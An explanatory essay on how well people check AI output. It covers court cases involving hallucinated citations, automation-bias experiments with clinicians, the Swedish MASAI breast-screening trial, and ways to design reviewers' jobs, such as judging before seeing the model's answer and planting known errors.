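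Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives the total on 23 November as 2,334. The quarterly figures for 2026 were 462, 435, 376 and, for the unfinished fourth quarter, 117.

The apparent decline may shrink or disappear as more cases are added to recent quarters. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. At the end of December 2025 the database held about 712, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin must therefore have added some 230 older decisions since then, increasing the pre-2026 total by about a third. A similar addition to the third quarter of 2026 would erase the decline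 since the first quarter. Courts also issue decisions long after the filings they concern. The Delaware order, for instance, concerned a brief from the year before.

Even a complete count would not measure deterrence, because it depends on three quantities:

recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with an unchecked error × share of those that a court notices and writes about

Fear of sanctions is supposed to reduce the second, and nobody knows the first or the third. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, counted 207 American entries involving lawyers for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to early October. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 2.25 times the 2025 figure. The database is compatible with either a fall or a rise in the rate per filing. The rate fell by a quarter if lawyers filed three times as many AI-assisted documents in 2026, but rose by half if they filed only one and a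 half times as many.

Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves does not help much either. Self-represented litigants account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries that Vaquill counted, and 64% of the entries in a British collection that the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) describes in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*. They have no licence to lose, but they also have less legal training and often no access to commercial databases, so they would probably make more of these errors even if sanctions had no effect on lawyers. Lee warns that his figures don't establish which group errs more often.

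Charlotin mostly credits better models for the decline. That is plausible, but *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson) found no steady improvement across eight generations of free ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1 invented or garbled 6.57% of its legal citations, significantly more than the best earlier version. Newer models also cited more cases per document, so the person who signs has more to check. The study doesn't cover the models of late 2026 or the paid ones that many law firms use.

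The penalties are modest. The median is $3,000 among American entries that involve lawyers and give a sum, by Vaquill's count. If courts caught one careless filing in twenty, that would come to $150 per careless filing, less than many lawyers charge for an hour. Embarrassment and the risk to a career must add a lot to the deterrent, though a lawyer who believes the citations are real won't expect either.

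Researchers can measure how many invented citations get through. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) audited 111 million references in scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 alone were hallucinated. Moderators and journals had caught only a fraction. A court system could audit random samples of briefs from before and after it raised its penalties. If the share with invented cases fell faster than in a neighbouring system that left its penalties unchanged, that would be evidence of deterrence.

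### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Many of the lawyers never looked at the evidence. In medical experiments, participants have the evidence in front of them and still often accept a wrong answer. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 breast scans using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions, and some were wrong.

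| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the advice was good. When it was bad, the most experienced group read more than twice as many scans correctly as the least experienced, but still got over half wrong. A hospital that has junior staff check the scans because the AI has already done the hard part is relying on the people least able to resist bad advice.

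In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients who were struggling to breathe. On their own, the clinicians diagnosed the cases with 73.0% accuracy. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Highlighting the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on was meant to help clinicians spot bad advice, but it did not significantly reduce that drop, even when those parts were irrelevant to the diagnosis.

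Training in AI isn't enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of instruction on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT, but for one group the advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group given sound advice throughout. If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases were lower by an average of about 23 points. The trial was small and used written cases, but these doctors were better prepared than most people who will have to approve a model's output.

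### When do people and AI do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI. Standard deviations make results from different tasks comparable.

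The average hides a split. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 over the people. Where the AI was better, adding a person cost 0.54. Two experiments from the review show the difference:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People who are good at a task can probably tell when the AI is wrong. In the hotel review experiment, participants did barely better than chance, so when they overruled the AI, it was often right. Sign-off will become less reliable as models improve, because reviewers will be worse than the AI at more of the work they check.

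These results don't mean that institutions should remove the person. The experiments mostly measure average performance, and an institution might accept a slight increase in ordinary errors if a person prevented a few disastrous ones. In most of the experiments, people also decided case by case how to use the AI's answer. But on the mixed diagnostic panels, doctors and models answered separately and a program combined their answers. These panels did better than either doctors or models alone.

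### A trial in which AI support worked

The strongest evidence in favour of people working with AI comes from breast screening in Sweden. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, an AI system first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the system marked suspicious areas on the riskier scans. A radiologist decided whom to call back.

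Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported the screening results in 2025. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in 2026, after two years of follow-up. Interval cancers are those that appear between screening rounds, and they include some that the readers had missed.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
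| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Scans read by radiologists, counting second readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The radiologists found more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and 98.5% of healthy women were correctly cleared in both groups. The drop in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that AI support was not much worse, and it ruled out a rise of more than 18%. Some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm, which is a problem with all screening.

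Three differences explain why the Swedish procedure worked when the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment did so badly. The experimenters deliberately gave their radiologists wrong advice, whereas the Swedish system was usually right. The Swedish procedure also used the AI to direct human attention, so the hardest scans still got two readers. And the Swedish radiologists were doing their normal job of looking for cancer in an image, rather than approving a finished report.

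MASAI had no AI-only group, so it can't show how much the radiologists contributed. It tested one system, with experienced readers, in one Swedish screening programme. The system did one narrow task and did not write persuasive explanations of its conclusions. Still, MASAI's final results are better evidence than any number of laboratory cases that an institution can reduce human checking without doing worse, provided it tests the whole procedure.

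### A thousand outputs a day

Suppose a model at an insurance company writes 1,000 letters a day and 2% of them contain a serious error. One reviewer has to approve them all and catches 60% of the errors. She stops 12 of the 20 bad letters and lets 8 through.

In an eight-hour day without breaks, the reviewer has 29 seconds for each letter. If a proper check took five minutes, the company would need eleven reviewers. She will also wrongly stop some good letters. At a rate of 5%, that makes 49 false alarms a day, or about four for every error she catches.

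Now the model improves, and only 0.2% of its letters are wrong. The reviewer goes most of a day without finding anything, her attention drifts, and the company sees that she rarely stops a letter and gives her five times as many. The catch rates in the last two rows are assumptions:

| | Letters a day | Bad letters | Time for each | Share caught | Bad letters sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1,000 | 20 | 29 seconds | 60% | 8 |
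| The model improves | 1,000 | 2 | 29 seconds | 60% | 0.8 |
| The reviewer's attention drifts | 1,000 | 2 | 29 seconds | 30% | 1.4 |
| The company adds work | 5,000 | 10 | 6 seconds | 20% | 8 |

The model is ten times as accurate, but customers receive as many bad letters as before. The company may be content with that because each letter is less likely to be bad. The reviewer, though, now reads 2,500 letters for every error she stops, up from 83, and it would be hard to say what her approval adds.

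Attention falls when errors are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 scans with known cancers into the normal work of a breast screening clinic, where fewer than one scan in a hundred shows cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists read the same scans in a set where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

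In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed off on more than 300,000 claim denials in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer program had picked out the claims, and the doctors did not open the patients' files. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete.

### Who takes the blame?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people in such jobs can become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for failures they may have had very little control over. She compares them with the part of a car that is built to collapse in a crash to protect the driver, except that they protect the technology and its makers.

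In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed, but she was looking at her phone. American crash investigators blamed her inattention, but also found that Uber had supervised its test drivers poorly and had done too little to prevent the complacency that comes from watching a machine that nearly always works. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

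The lawyers are a less clear example. They chose to use the AI, they could have read the cases, and most weren't working to someone else's quota. In its order in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina held that a lawyer is responsible for the authorities he presents, however they got into the brief. That seems right for someone who controls his own work, but a junior employee with 29 seconds per letter does not, and punishing her would not give her successor any more time. Where the firm sets the pace, the firm has to face the penalty, for the same reasons that a developer or deployer who can change the system has to face liability.

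### Designing the reviewer's job

One remedy for automation bias is to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two similar interventions with 199 participants. As a group, the three reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so a company that chooses software by staff preference may pick a less effective design.

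Whether people form their own judgement before or after seeing the AI's may matter less when the advice is good. In a 2025 trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 70 doctors diagnosed written cases with a language model. Those who saw its opinion first scored 85%, those who gave their own first scored 82%, and doctors with ordinary reference sources scored 75%. The difference between the first two groups could be due to chance. The trial did not include deliberately wrong advice, and an independent first judgement should help most when the advice is wrong.

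Judging first also takes a lot of time, since the reviewer has to do the whole task again. An institution might reserve it for decisions that are hard to reverse, or for a random sample of the rest.

Planting known errors gives a reviewer something to find and measures how many she misses. Software at many airports does this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, then telling the screener that it was a test. If the insurance company planted five bad letters a day, after 20 working days it would know the reviewer's catch rate to within about ten percentage points. It would have noticed the fall from 60% to 30% long before customers complained. This works only if the reviewer can't recognise the planted letters by their style.

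Having the reviewer read fewer letters more carefully catches more errors only if the letters are first sorted by how likely they are to contain one. Suppose she spends five minutes each on 96 letters, about a tenth of the total, and catches 90% of the errors in them. If she picks the letters at random, they will contain about two of the original 20 errors, far fewer than she would catch by skimming every letter. To beat skimming, the sorting must put at least 14 of the 20 errors in her pile. MASAI's risk scores did this kind of sorting, and a model's stated confidence might do it if it is well calibrated. The comparison changes for long documents such as legal briefs, because a reviewer can't catch 60% of the errors in one in 29 seconds.

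A program can take over the parts of a review that need no judgement, such as looking up citations. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 with search tools found every invented case and 84% of the real cases cited for something they don't support. It caught only 18.2% of wrong page references, mainly because free databases often lack the official page numbers. A person without a subscription would have the same trouble, so reviewers need access to evidence as well as time.

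All of these measures will sometimes fail, and Laux argues that institutions should plan for overseers who are incompetent or have bad incentives. He suggests that people who review decisions afterwards, for instance by reading the system's logs, can check the work of those who can change a decision as it is made. His six principles come from democratic theory, where citizens trust officials more because the system assumes they may fail. The principles include collective decisions, limited terms, transparency and a requirement to justify the oversight arrangement.

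At the insurance company, a second person would regularly reread some approved letters without knowing who approved them, and reviewers would rotate out of the job before it became automatic. The software can record how long each letter was open and whether the reviewer looked at the customer's file. The manager who sets the daily quota should also have to sign for that quota, since the reviewer usually can't change it.
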